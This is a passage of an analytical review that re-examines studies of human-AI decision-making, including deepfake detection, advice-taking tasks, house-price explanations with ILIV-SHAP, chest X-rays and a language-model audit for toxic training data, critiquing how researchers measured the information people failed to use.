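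Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble with numbers and lack of care. The median judgment took ten seconds. Participants may also have thought it worse to miss a re-arrest than to predict one wrongly. The bonus treated both errors alike, but someone who considers a miss twice as bad should say "yes" at any probability above one third.

Judges also have to consider how serious the offence was, which the experiment's payoff for predicting re-arrest leaves out. In the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68 percent of people charged with drug felonies and 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanors, although the re-arrest rates were almost the same, at 47 and 45 percent.

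## Detecting deepfake videos

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) reports an experiment in which people watched short videos and judged whether each was a deepfake, a video in which a neural network has swapped or altered someone's face. As in the re-arrest experiment, participants were given a percentage and no explanation. Everyone who saw the AI's prediction had already answered alone, so the re-scorers didn't have to estimate any first answers, unlike with the hotel reviews and the LSAT questions.

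### The experiment

The videos came from a contest in 2019 and 2020, in which technology companies offered a million dollars for the best deepfake detection software. Each video lasts ten seconds and shows unknown actors saying nothing controversial, so viewers could rely only on visual clues. The winning model beat 2,115 others and correctly classified 65 percent of 4,000 videos it had not been trained on.

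Groh and colleagues ran two experiments on a public website. In the first, 5,524 visitors saw a real video next to a deepfake made from it and tried to pick out the fake without help from the AI.

The second experiment had 9,492 participants. Groh and colleagues recruited 304 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and the other 9,188 found the website themselves. Participants saw one video at a time and knew that half were fake. They used a slider to give a probability that the video was a deepfake, then saw the winning model's probability and could change their answer. The main analysis covers 50 videos drawn at random from the 4,000. In half of the trials, the video was upside down, the face was split and misaligned, or a black bar covered the eyes. These changes tested whether people's special skill at perceiving faces helps them spot fakes. It seems to,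 since each change lowered recruited participants' accuracy by four to six points.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants alone | 66% |
| Recruited participants after seeing the model's prediction | 73% |
| Model on the same 50 videos | 80% |
| Model on all 4,000 videos | 65% |

An answer counts as right only if it puts more than 50 percent on the truth, so an answer of exactly 50 percent counts as a miss. This rule affects the model more than the people. Seven of the model's ten misses were predictions of exactly 50 percent, and the other three put more than 50 percent on the wrong answer.

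Groh and colleagues drew three main conclusions. People and the model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. And bad predictions often misled people. On the 40 videos that the model got right, seeing its prediction made people's answers 10.4 percent more accurate on average. On the other ten, it made them 2.7 percent less accurate.

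The second conclusion, which sounds like complementary performance, holds for crowds but not for individuals, who scored 73 percent against the model's 80. When Groh and colleagues averaged the answers people gave for each video after seeing the model's prediction, the average separated fakes from real videos better than the model did.

### The wrong number of participants

Guo and colleagues re-scored the data in their 2025 paper on human-complementary information, which appeared at a 2026 conference as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They report that 5,524 people recruited through Prolific answered once alone and once with the AI's help.

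The 5,524 participants were in the first experiment. They came to the website unprompted, gave no probabilities and saw no predictions. The re-scored data must come from the second experiment, because only that one recorded answers in two steps. The description doesn't specify whether Guo and colleagues used the 304 recruits, the 9,188 visitors or both, or whether they included the trials with altered videos. The choice of group could matter, because visitors were right 69 percent of the time, slightly more often than recruits.

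They also give the AI's accuracy as 65 percent, which is correct for the full set of 4,000 videos but much too low for the 50 that participants saw.

### How much information the answers held

The re-scoring uses the same payoff as the re-arrest task, a Brier score equal to one minus the squared error. Groh and colleagues had scored answers by their absolute distance from the truth, which is not a proper scoring rule.

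Half of the videos were fake, so the prior-only baseline is 0.75, the payoff for always answering 50 percent. Guo and colleagues say that randomly guessing 0 or 100 percent would earn the same, but that would average only 0.5. The value of information therefore can't exceed 0.25, the difference between 0.75 and a perfect score of 1.

Guo and colleagues couldn't calculate an ideal decision-maker's payoff from whole videos, so they used seven yes/no labels that the original team had assigned by hand. The labels record whether a video is grainy, blurry or dark, and whether it contains a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction or a person with dark skin. The ceiling is the payoff for an ideal decision-maker who sees these labels, the AI's prediction, and the participant's answers before and after seeing that prediction.

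Guo and colleagues then treated each set of answers as a signal in its own right. They calculated the information in decisions, meaning what an ideal decision-maker could earn from the answers alone, and expressed it as a share of the total:

- the AI's predictions held about 65 percent;
- people's unaided answers held about 15 percent;
- people's answers after seeing the prediction held about 30 percent.

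The 65 percent matches the AI's 65 percent accuracy on the full set of videos only by coincidence.

The original paper lists the model's prediction for every video, so the first share can be checked. Taken at face value, the 50 predictions earn an average Brier payoff of about 0.913, which is 0.163 above the baseline, or 65 percent of the maximum possible gain of 0.25. This matches the reported share, which suggests that the ceiling was close to a perfect score, at least if Guo and colleagues used these 50 videos unchanged.

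The second share is also plausible. On unaltered videos, the video was fake 70 percent of the time when recruited participants leaned towards "fake" and 35 percent of the time when they leaned towards "real". An ideal decision-maker who knew only which way a person leaned would put the chance of a fake at 70 or 35 percent and score about 0.781, which is 12 percent of the maximum. People's stated confidence could account for the rest of the 15 percent.

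The nearly perfect ceiling is suspicious because seven rough labels, even combined with one person's answers and an imperfect AI's prediction, should not be enough to settle whether an unfamiliar video is fake. But the study used only 50 videos, and the labels and the AI's exact percentage together identify most of them. The ideal decision-maker may therefore have come close to identifying each video and looking up its answer, a problem that also affected the LSAT re-scoring. With new videos, the ceiling would probably be lower and all three shares higher.

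The total also covers only what Guo and colleagues measured. A viewer might notice an odd mouth movement or a badly lit chin, which none of the seven labels would record. If the ceiling was nearly perfect, such details could hardly have raised it. But in a larger set of videos, where the labels no longer identified each video, these details could make up much of the available information.

### Why 15 percent sounds so low

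Guo and colleagues call people's unaided answers "only weakly informative", although recruited participants were right two thirds of the time. Much of this contrast comes from the payoff used to score the answers.

Suppose someone's yes/no answers are right 75 percent of the time, for real and fake videos alike. If the payoff is one point per correct answer, guessing averages 0.5 and perfect answers average 1, so this person's answers achieve half of the possible gain. Under the Brier score, an ideal decision-maker who sees the answers will report a 75 or 25 percent chance that a video is fake and average 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.8125. That is only a quarter of the way from 0.75, the score for always reporting 50 percent, to 1. In general, the share of the possible gain under the Brier score is the square of the share under the simpler payoff, so middling accuracy looks much worse.

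| | Share of possible gain, one point per right answer | Share of information, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 32% | about 15% |
| People after seeing the prediction | 46% | about 30% |
| AI | 60% | about 65% |

The first column uses the accuracy figures above and assumes that perfection is possible. By that measure, people alone gained about half as much as the AI. By the Brier score, their answers contained less than a quarter as much information as the AI's predictions. The Brier score reasonably gives the AI credit for often assigning probabilities of 98 or 99 percent and being right when it did, which a payoff that counts only right and wrong answers does not. But the shares for deepfakes can't be compared with those for hotel reviews or product reviews, because Guo, Hullman and their colleagues counted right answers for those tasks.

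### Did people just copy the AI?

The AI's predictions contained 65 percent of the information, while the answers people gave just after seeing them contained 30 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were "simply relying on AI predictions" without processing the information in them.

The drop from 65 to 30 percent shows that people mostly didn't copy the AI's percentage. If they had copied it every time, their answers would have held as much information as its predictions.

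Guo and colleagues base their conclusion on the seven labels. For each label, they calculated how much an ideal decision-maker who already had people's answers would gain from it. These gains were nearly the same before and after people saw the AI's prediction, apart from a small improvement for flickering faces. They were quite different when the ideal decision-maker had the AI's predictions instead. If people had copied the AI, the gains after they saw its prediction would have been close to those calculated from the AI's predictions, so this evidence also suggests that most people stuck with their own judgments.

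The original results show this more directly. People changed their answers in only 24 percent of trials, and the median participant spent three seconds deciding whether to change an answer. In 12 percent of trials, the change took the answer across 50 percent. Since accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, about 9 or 10 of every 100 answers must have gone from wrong to right, and 2 or 3 from right to wrong.

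People could have corrected far more of their mistakes. Their average score was almost identical on the 40 videos the model got right and the ten it missed, so their mistakes seem to have been unrelated to the model's. If so, about 27 of every 100 first answers were wrong on a video the model got right (34 percent of 80). People corrected roughly a third of these. As in the re-arrest experiment, they relied on the AI too little.

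Part of the conclusion could still hold if people copied the AI blindly on some videos and ignored it on the others. If they copied it in a random 24 percent of trials, their answers would contain at most 0.24 × 65 + 0.76 × 15, or about 27 percent of the information. That is close to the reported 30 percent, given how rough these figures are. The re-scoring is therefore compatible with people following the AI only occasionally, with little sense of when they should.

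An extra part of the experiment gives some support for this. Participants also saw two deepfakes of political leaders, Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The model had been trained on face swaps, but these videos altered the lips to match new speech. It gave the Kim video a 2 percent chance of being fake and the Putin video an 8 percent chance. After participants saw these predictions, the share who were right fell from 56 to 34 percent for Kim and from 70 to 55 percent for Putin. So at least 39 percent of those who had been right about Kim changed their minds, as did at least 21 percent of those who had been right about Putin. On the ordinary videos, about a third of people who were wrong changed their minds after seeing a correct prediction. Two videos are not much evidence, but people seem to have followed the AI about as readily when it was badly wrong as when it was right.

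This fits Guo and colleagues' other point about the result, that people are bad at telling when the AI's predictions are correct. That skill mattered little on the 50 ordinary videos, though, because the AI was clearly wrong on only three. Copying the AI would have worked very well there but very badly on the videos of the leaders.

### Flickering faces

In an earlier workshop paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers used a different method to calculate how much each of the seven labels would add to people's answers or to the AI's predictions.

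The 2025 analysis adds one label at a time, which can miss information that two labels provide only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and you win if the coins differ. Your chance of having won is still one half after you see one coin, so you need to see both to know. To allow for such cases, the workshop paper uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It adds each label to all 64 possible combinations of the other six, measures the improvement in payoff each time, and averages the results so that each combination size has equal total weight.

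In the later paper, Guo and colleagues say they saw no sign of labels that were valuable only together, so the two methods should agree. They do agree on the label for flickering faces. In the workshop analysis, this label added the most of any label to people's unaided answers and the least to the AI's predictions. In the 2025 analysis, it also added more to people's answers than to the AI's predictions. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people close only a little of this gap.

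People noticed the flickering. Groh and colleagues found that recruited participants were 24 percentage points more accurate when a face flickered, while the model was 17 points more accurate. A label can still add a great deal to people's answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 200 videos, and only fakes flicker.

| | Person says fake | Person says real |
|---|---|---|
| 32 fakes with a flickering face | 24 | 8 |
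| 68 other fakes | 34 | 34 |
| 100 real videos | 25 | 75 |

The person catches 75 percent of the flickering fakes and half of the others, and is right 66.5 percent of the time overall. An ideal decision-maker who sees only the person's answers can't tell which of the 83 "fake" verdicts were for flickering videos, so it has to treat them all alike, and 70 percent of them are correct. With the label, it is certain about all 32 flickering fakes. Its payoff rises from about 0.778 to 0.811, a larger gain than the person's answers gave over the baseline of 0.75.

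"Unused" information includes clues that people noticed but didn't weigh heavily enough or didn't express in their answers. Someone who sees a face flicker and says "75 percent fake" has used the clue, but the ideal decision-maker would have said 100 percent. The AI's answers were typically closer to the ideal.

### The label for dark skin

The results for skin colour are harder to interpret. In the 2025 analysis, the label for a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's answers. Guo and colleagues infer that people relied more than the AI on information associated with this label. The workshop paper also reports that the AI used this label the least of the seven, and calls it the "second most important feature" for participants.

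That phrase is confusing because the workshop paper ranks labels by how much they would add to a set of answers, so the top label for the AI is the one its predictions reflect least. If the label ranked second for participants, it was also one of the clues their answers reflected least. The comparison between people and the AI could still hold, since the label may have added less to people's answers than to the AI's predictions. But it wouldn't follow that skin colour weighed heavily in people's judgments.

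A label can also add information even if, on its own, it doesn't help identify fake videos. Suppose half of the videos in each group are fake, but the AI's confident predictions are right 95 percent of the time for people with light skin and 75 percent of the time for people with dark skin. An ideal decision-maker who knows the person's skin colour can then better judge how far to trust the AI, and so gets a higher payoff.

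Groh and colleagues found that the model was 11.8 percent less accurate on videos that included a person with dark skin, and recruited participants were 8.8 percent less accurate. Only 12 of the 50 videos had this label, and the model's drop was not statistically significant. If the drop was real, the information the label adds to the AI's predictions would come at least partly from the AI's weakness on those videos, and the remedy would be a better model. With only 12 videos, the label could also have been informative merely because the sample happened to include unequal numbers of fake and real videos with that label. In that case, neither people nor an AI should use it.

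### Would an explanation have helped?

Both re-scorings suggest that explanations might help people use information they missed. The workshop paper proposes drawing attention to clues that the AI uses but people don't, and flickering faces are the obvious candidate. Groh and colleagues had also called for more explainable AI that would tell people what kind of video they were watching and how well humans and the model usually do on that kind. For example, the model was much worse at recognizing real videos when two people appeared in them, while participants had no trouble with these.

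These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them, because nobody saw an explanation. The AI's predictions already reflected the flickering, so people could have got most of that information by following the AI more often. An explanation that pointed to the flicker might persuade them to do so, and on these videos persuasion alone would have raised their accuracy, as it seems to have done in the hotel experiment. A warning about videos with two people would instead tell them when to overrule the AI, so only the warning is likely to help when the AI is wrong.

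### Are people as good as the model?

Groh and colleagues concluded that people and the model were similarly accurate, but under the re-scoring the model provides more than four times as much information as people do. Both findings depend on whose answers and which videos are counted.

The re-scoring treats each person's answer as a separate signal. Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors, and in the original study the averaged answers were right on 76 percent of videos for recruits and 80 percent for visitors. The model was also right on 80 percent. The re-scoring is therefore a useful correction for anyone who reads "similarly accurate" as a claim about one person watching one video, but it doesn't show that people as a group had little to contribute.

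The choice of videos also favoured the model. It was right on 80 percent of the 50 videos but 65 percent of the full 4,000, a difference Groh and colleagues report as significant. On a more typical sample, its predictions would have been less informative, and its lead over individuals might have vanished. Their first experiment made people look better than the model, for an equally accidental reason. Of the participants who saw at least ten pairs of videos, 82 percent scored above the model's 65 percent, but they had the easier task of comparing two videos side by side, and the model's score came from different videos.

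The re-scoring confirms that seeing the prediction helped individuals. It also shows that the information in their answers roughly doubled but was still less than half of what was on the screen, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

These results don't show whether people or models would do better today, because the model was the best of 2020 and the deepfakes were made with the techniques of that time. *Is this real?* (2026) compared people with detection algorithms on still images and on videos of unfamiliar people. According to a summary from the University of Florida (2026), the algorithms may now be better than people at spotting fake images, but people were still better at spotting fake videos.

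## Does missing information predict gains from AI advice?

In the deepfake experiment, the AI's predictions contained information that people's own answers lacked, and seeing the predictions improved people's accuracy. In the product-review experiment, the highlights contained almost no such information, and accuracy hardly changed. Both results suggest people should gain most from an AI or an explanation when it contains information their own decisions lack. If that is true, a designer could calculate this human-complementary information from people's unaided decisions and predict who will benefit.

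The definitions alone don't guarantee that missing information predicts gains from AI advice, because real people may ignore information that an ideal decision-maker would use. They may also gain in other ways, for example by learning to express what they already know. Researchers have tested whether larger amounts of missing information go with larger gains on two datasets, one older and one collected for the purpose.

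### Four quick tasks

The older data come from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). Each online participant answered 32 questions of one kind. Some chose which of two periods a painting came from, and some which of two American cities a photograph showed. Others judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described by a few census facts earned at least $50,000 a year. Everyone answered on a slider, then saw the advice marked on the same slider and could change their answer.

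The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, not the output of an AI. The team randomly shifted this average on half of the occasions, either towards the right answer or away from it. They told half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from people.

The calculation treats any advice as a signal, regardless of who produced it. But an average of people's answers helps mostly by cancelling out individual errors, and it still contains the mistakes that most people make. An AI that relies on different cues than people do might give different results.

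Guo and colleagues used squared error to re-score the published dataset of 34,783 predictions from 1,088 people. The table also shows people's squared error before they saw the advice, and how many percentage points more accurate the advice was than unaided people in the original study's main groups.

| Task | Human-complementary information | Reduction in error | People's error alone | Advice's lead in accuracy |
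|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 0.243 | 10.9 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.214 | 6.0 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 3.0 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.196 | 8.4 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the human-complementary information in the advice predicts how much people improve. Art and Sarcasm rank first and second on both complementary information and improvement. But Cities had the least complementary information, and people still improved two and a half times as much on it as on Census.

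Four tasks are too few to establish the pattern. Two unrelated rankings of four tasks would match this closely, with at most one neighbouring pair swapped, one time in six. The correlation between the first two columns is 0.69, and with four points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance 31 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for the information values, such as 0.175 to 0.180 for Art, but these show only how precisely they measured each task, while the claim is about differences between tasks.

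### Simpler predictors do as well

People's initial error, before they saw any advice, ranks the four tasks in the same order as human-complementary information does. Predicting that people would improve most where they did worst would therefore have given the same ranking without an ideal decision-maker. Initial error also correlates more strongly with the reduction in error than human-complementary information does, at 0.85, though this is partly because the reduction is calculated from the initial error.

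The advice's lead in accuracy correlates even more strongly with the gains, at 0.93. This isn't statistically significant either, because with four data points the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Still, these data give no reason to prefer the more elaborate measure.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the answers. Among participants who thought the advice came from an AI, the share of correct answers rose by 11.8 percentage points on Art, 6.2 on Cities, 3.5 on Census and 3.3 on Sarcasm, which moves Sarcasm from second place to last. A fair test of the prediction on this scale would recalculate the missing information with one point per correct answer, and that might also change how the tasks rank on missing information.

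The participants in the four tasks were not quite comparable. The original team ran Art and Sarcasm in Britain and Asia as well as the United States, and told some of the Art participants that the advice was 65 or 95 percent accurate instead of 80. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) dealt with this by including only Americans who were told 80 percent, which left 471 people. Guo and colleagues mention no such restriction.

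### Was so much information really missing?

The values for Art and Sarcasm look too high. On Art, unaided people were right about 66 percent of the time. An ideal decision-maker who knew only which way each person leaned would have a squared error of at most 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.225. If the advice then lowers that error by 0.177, at most 0.048 remains. An error that small requires the ideal decision-maker to be right on at least 90 percent of the questions.

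The advice was right only 77 percent of the time. Combining it with one person's answer should not lift accuracy to 90 percent, because that person tends to get the same hard questions wrong. The same arithmetic gives at least 93 percent for Sarcasm, where the advice was right 79 percent of the time. For Census and Cities it gives minimums of about 81 and 78 percent, which are more plausible.

As in the LSAT and deepfake re-scorings, the ideal decision-maker may have been looking up answers. Each task had only 32 questions, and everyone received nearly the same advice on each, apart from the random shifts, so the exact position of the mark largely identifies the question. Nobody may have been able to extract some of the information that people supposedly lacked on Art and Sarcasm from advice on a new question.

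### The same information, different gains

A better way to test the prediction is to hold the information fixed and see whether the gains stay the same. The original experiment did this by labeling equivalent advice as coming from either an AI or humans. On Art, people who thought the advice came from an AI gained 11.8 points of accuracy, while those who thought it came from humans gained 7.1. The difference arose mainly because people changed their answers more often when they believed the source was good at the task. On Sarcasm, where most expected humans to do better, people changed their answers less often when the advice was labeled as AI. Across the four tasks, people changed their answers in only 34 to 55 percent of cases.

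In a follow-up, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated the advice's confidence by moving every mark farther from the middle of the slider, but never across it. An ideal decision-maker who knows the formula can reverse it, so the exaggerated advice contains the same information as the original. People's final answers improved anyway. The researchers present this result as evidence about how people respond to confidence, and warn against exaggerating confidence in practice because it can mislead people.

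Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found another difference between tasks that may explain why Cities and Census don't fit the order. They call advice aligned if an outcome never becomes less likely as the advice's confidence or the person's own confidence rises. Without alignment, cases with 70 percent confidence from both might turn out to be a "yes" less often than cases with 60 percent from both. Someone who sensibly trusts higher confidence more would then make mistakes, even though an ideal decision-maker could learn the exceptions.

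Of the four tasks, alignment was best in Cities and worst in Census. Cities was also the only task in which people with advice distinguished the two outcomes better than the advice alone did. This fits the unexpected results, but people gained more on Art than on Cities, so alignment doesn't explain everything. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution because they were comparing four different tasks, and the same caution applies to Guo and colleagues.

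*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people that directly varied alignment, meaning how well people's confidence fit with the AI's. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. When their first guess was not the best one, participants with well-aligned advice switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those with badly aligned advice.

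That comparison is confounded because different cards also gave people different information. Another group saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with the AI's percentages adjusted to suit people's confidence. An ideal decision-maker who knew the original percentage and the person's confidence could have worked out the adjusted figure, so the adjustment added no information. People in this group ended on the best guess about two percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group, a small gain that missing information cannot explain.

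In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe the gain from advice as the new information it contains minus a penalty for using it badly. Human-complementary information measures only the new information, so it will rank tasks correctly by gain only if the penalty is similar across tasks or too small to matter.

The penalty they study comes from double-counting. Suppose a doctor reads a blood test that puts the chance of a disease at 70 percent, and an AI reads the same test and also reports 70 percent. A doctor who treats this as independent confirmation squares the odds of 7 to 3, getting 49 to 9, or 84 percent. The true chance is still 70 percent, so the doctor's expected squared error rises from 0.21 to about 0.23. If the AI had also seen one weak extra clue, its advice would contain new information but could still leave the doctor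 worse off. In their model, this happens when the AI is weak and its evidence overlaps moderately with the person's. When the overlap is small, even someone who double-counts benefits.

### Two equally accurate house-price models

Guo and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which they tried to vary only the missing information. They recruited 421 Americans through Prolific to guess the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person priced 12 houses alone, then priced them again with an AI's prediction on the screen.

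Participants saw six facts about each house. Four were easy to understand: the year of construction, living area, garage size and number of fireplaces. The other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with values on an altered scale, so that people could make little sense of them.

One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The team added noise to the six-fact AI's inputs so that it wouldn't be more accurate. The two then missed the true price by an average of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. But an ideal decision-maker who already had people's guesses could reduce the average error by a further 4.6 percentage points using the six-fact AI, compared with 2.0 using the four-fact AI.

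This difference was worth little money to participants. They earned three dollars plus a bonus of up to three more, which shrank as their squared error grew. Because only half of the guesses came after the advice, the extra information from the six-fact AI was worth about 11 cents in bonus, and the extra information from the other AI about 6 cents.

### How ILIV-SHAP picks out what people lack

A third of the participants saw only the prediction, and a third also saw ordinary SHAP values, which show how many dollars each fact added to the predicted price or took off it. The rest saw the SHAP values with some rows highlighted by a new method, ILIV-SHAP. The first part of the name stands for "instance-level information value", meaning the value of information for one particular case. The method works as follows:

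1. Before the main study, other participants price the houses without help. Their guesses show what people can already work out.
2. For one house, the program calculates how much an ideal decision-maker who has such guesses would gain by also learning the AI's prediction.
3. It then takes one fact away. It replaces the prediction with the average prediction for houses that share the remaining facts, and calculates the gain again. The ideal decision-maker is now acting on a less accurate prediction, so the gain usually falls.
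4. It repeats this with different combinations of facts missing and averages the losses. The average is that fact's score, and the scores of all six facts add up to the value of the whole prediction.
5. The screen lists the facts in order of their scores and highlights those worth at least 25 cents of bonus.

Ordinary SHAP removes facts in the same way, but it measures the change in the prediction instead of the change in payoff, so the two methods can rank facts differently. For one house built in 1900, the number of fireplaces lowered the six-fact AI's prediction by $13,300 and Feature Y lowered it by $6,200. ILIV-SHAP still listed Feature Y first because people could not have taken it into account themselves.

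A highlight on Feature Y shows that the AI has found something useful that people tend to miss, without revealing what Feature Y is. This gives people a reason to trust the prediction more for that house. Guo and colleagues had recommended a similar kind of explanation after the LSAT re-scoring.

### What happened to people's errors

The table shows by how many percentage points people's average error fell between their first and second guesses, with 95 percent intervals.

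| | Prediction only | Ordinary SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fact AI (more missing information) | 5.96 [5.50, 6.42] | 5.88 [5.47, 6.28] | 6.94 [6.50, 7.38] |
| Four-fact AI (less missing information) | 6.33 [5.90, 6.76] | 6.22 [5.71, 6.72] | 5.31 [4.80, 5.83] |

The team predicted that people would do better with the six-fact AI. Averaged over the three displays, errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-fact AI and 5.96 with the four-fact AI, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). With the prediction alone or with ordinary SHAP, people improved slightly more with the four-fact AI, which had less to add. The paper's introduction nevertheless reports that the AI with more human-complementary information led to greater improvements.

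The two AIs helped about equally, perhaps because most of the improvement had nothing to do with missing information. With the four-fact AI, errors fell by about 6 points, three times the 2.0 that the calculation allows for new information. This is possible because the calculation first lets the ideal decision-maker correct people's guesses. If people generally guess too high for Ames, the ideal decision-maker adjusts for that without an AI. Real participants had no such correction until they saw a few predictions, and they could have learned the local price level from either AI.

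The results matched the team's other prediction, that ILIV-SHAP would help most with the six-fact AI. Its highlights reduced errors by about one point more than ordinary SHAP (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). With the four-fact AI, however, people did about one point worse with the highlights. Averaged over both AIs, errors fell by 6.1 points whether people saw the highlights, ordinary SHAP or no explanation. In the abstract of the version published at a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues say that ILIV-SHAP reduced errors reliably more than ordinary SHAP, but they don't mention that this held for only one of the AIs.

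The pattern makes some sense. Highlights help when they point to a gap in people's knowledge, but they may distract people or make them doubt their own reading when they mark facts people already understand. However, the calculation could not have predicted the harm, just as it could not for the beer reviews.

The statistics also have problems. Guo and colleagues calculated the reductions from a regression model instead of directly from people's guesses. Their printed formula has terms for the AI, the explanation, and whether the guess came before or after the advice, but none that lets the effect of the advice differ between groups. Such a model assumes that advice shrinks everyone's errors by roughly the same proportion, so it estimates a larger reduction for any group that was less accurate overall, whether or not its explanation helped. If they used the printed formula, the differences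 in the table may reflect who happened to be in each group.

The intervals are probably also too narrow. They match intervals calculated by treating each person's 12 answers as independent. If the results from each person had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the advantage over ordinary SHAP would no longer be significant after the same correction. The tests also assume that the change in error had a standard deviation of only about 6.5 points, yet about a quarter of second guesses differed from the first by roughly half the price of the house or more. A standard deviation that low looks more like variation in the model's estimates than in people's answers.

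The successful group, which had the six-fact AI and the highlights, did not outperform its AI either. People's final guesses differed from the AI's prediction by an average of 30 percent of the sale price. The AI's average error was 14 percent, so the group's average error must have been at least 16 percent. A few extreme guesses seem to have raised the 30 percent average, because three quarters of the guesses were within about 25 percent of the prediction.

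At best, the experiment supports the narrow claim that when an AI uses important facts that people cannot interpret, telling people where those facts matter can improve their decisions a little. Guo and colleagues say they built in the complementarity to show that the method can work. They disguised two facts and gave them to only one AI. In a hospital or a bank, nobody knows beforehand which facts the staff are missing, and the staff often know things that the AI doesn't. The experiment also had no group that saw randomly chosen highlights, which worked almost as well as the real ones in the hotel-review study.

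### Chest X-rays

Two other demonstrations apply the calculation without testing it on people. In the earlier chest X-ray example, Hullman and colleagues found that none of their four types of explanation added much to the decisions inferred from radiologists' reports. On their own, the two types that showed a similar case were more informative than the two that showed feature weights.

The images could have added 0.12 to those decisions. To two decimals, that equals the images' whole value over the prior-only baseline, so the inferred decisions must have contained almost no information about the disease. We may learn little about radiologists from this, because Hullman and colleagues derived the decisions by applying rules to eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, and the doctors who wrote the reports were not making that decision.

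Guo and colleagues studied AI predictions instead of explanations, using the same collection of X-rays but a different payoff and a different way of turning reports into judgments. Each of five image-recognition models supplied at least 20 percent of the total available information that the radiologists' judgments lacked. The judgments also contained information that the models lacked. If missing information predicts gains from AI advice, a hospital should expect more from showing doctors the AI's risk estimate than from adding a heatmap. But no doctor saw either one in these studies, so whether doctors would gain is unknown.

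### An audit for toxic training data

In the other demonstration, Hullman and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. The task was to read a prompt and a model's continuation, and decide whether that model was trained on the toxic comments.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, that people can try to interpret. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of each feature. The auditor saw descriptions of one to five of the most important features. Qwen3-14B also acted as the auditor, so these results include no human decisions.

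| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

For an ideal decision-maker, the information in the explanations increased up to the third feature, when it was close to all that was available, and then levelled off. The features contained more than half of the information that the auditor's unaided answers lacked. The auditor gained at most four percentage points from this information, and Hullman and colleagues conclude that the auditor left much of it unused.

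The gains also did not rise in step with the information. They stayed at zero when the second feature added information, then doubled from the third feature to the fifth, although the fourth and fifth added almost none. Perhaps the later descriptions repeated earlier clues in words that the auditor could use more easily. A person might respond quite differently, especially since the same language model wrote the descriptions and acted as the auditor.

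## Whether the ceiling is a fair standard and how many studies it fits

In the toxicity audit, Hullman and colleagues did not tell the language model that acted as auditor how common toxic training data was, or give it examples of the features that go with such data. The ideal decision-maker knew both. Many human participants have also lacked this kind of information, so it's reasonable to object that the ceiling is an unfair standard for them.

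### What researchers have to tell participants

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) sets a strict rule for calling people's decisions flawed. The experiment must give participants enough information for an ideal decision-maker in their place to identify the best choice. Participants have to know which answers they can give, what the possible truths are, and how the researchers will score each answer, even if no money depends on the score. They also need enough information about how the signals relate to the truth to work out the probabilities. Researchers can provide this by displaying the probability itself, giving the base rate along with some labelled examples, or revealing the right answer after each trial.

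The rule is stricter than it sounds. In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with help from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. They see the AI's prediction and its confidence, and lose 50 cents for every mistake. Those who also see an explanation follow wrong advice more often than those who don't, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline reject this conclusion because the participants never learned how common delays were, and the confidence figure gave the AI's chance of being right without accounting for which prediction it had made.

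Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose the AI is 80 percent confident about 100 flights. It predicts that 80 of them will be on time and is right about 72, and it predicts that the other 20 will be delayed and is right about 8. It is right 80 times out of 100, as stated. But a flight that it expects to be delayed has a 60 percent chance of being on time, so someone who trusts the figure and declines to book will usually be wrong. (This couldn't happen if the figure were exact for every single flight, because the features of the flight already determine the AI's prediction.)

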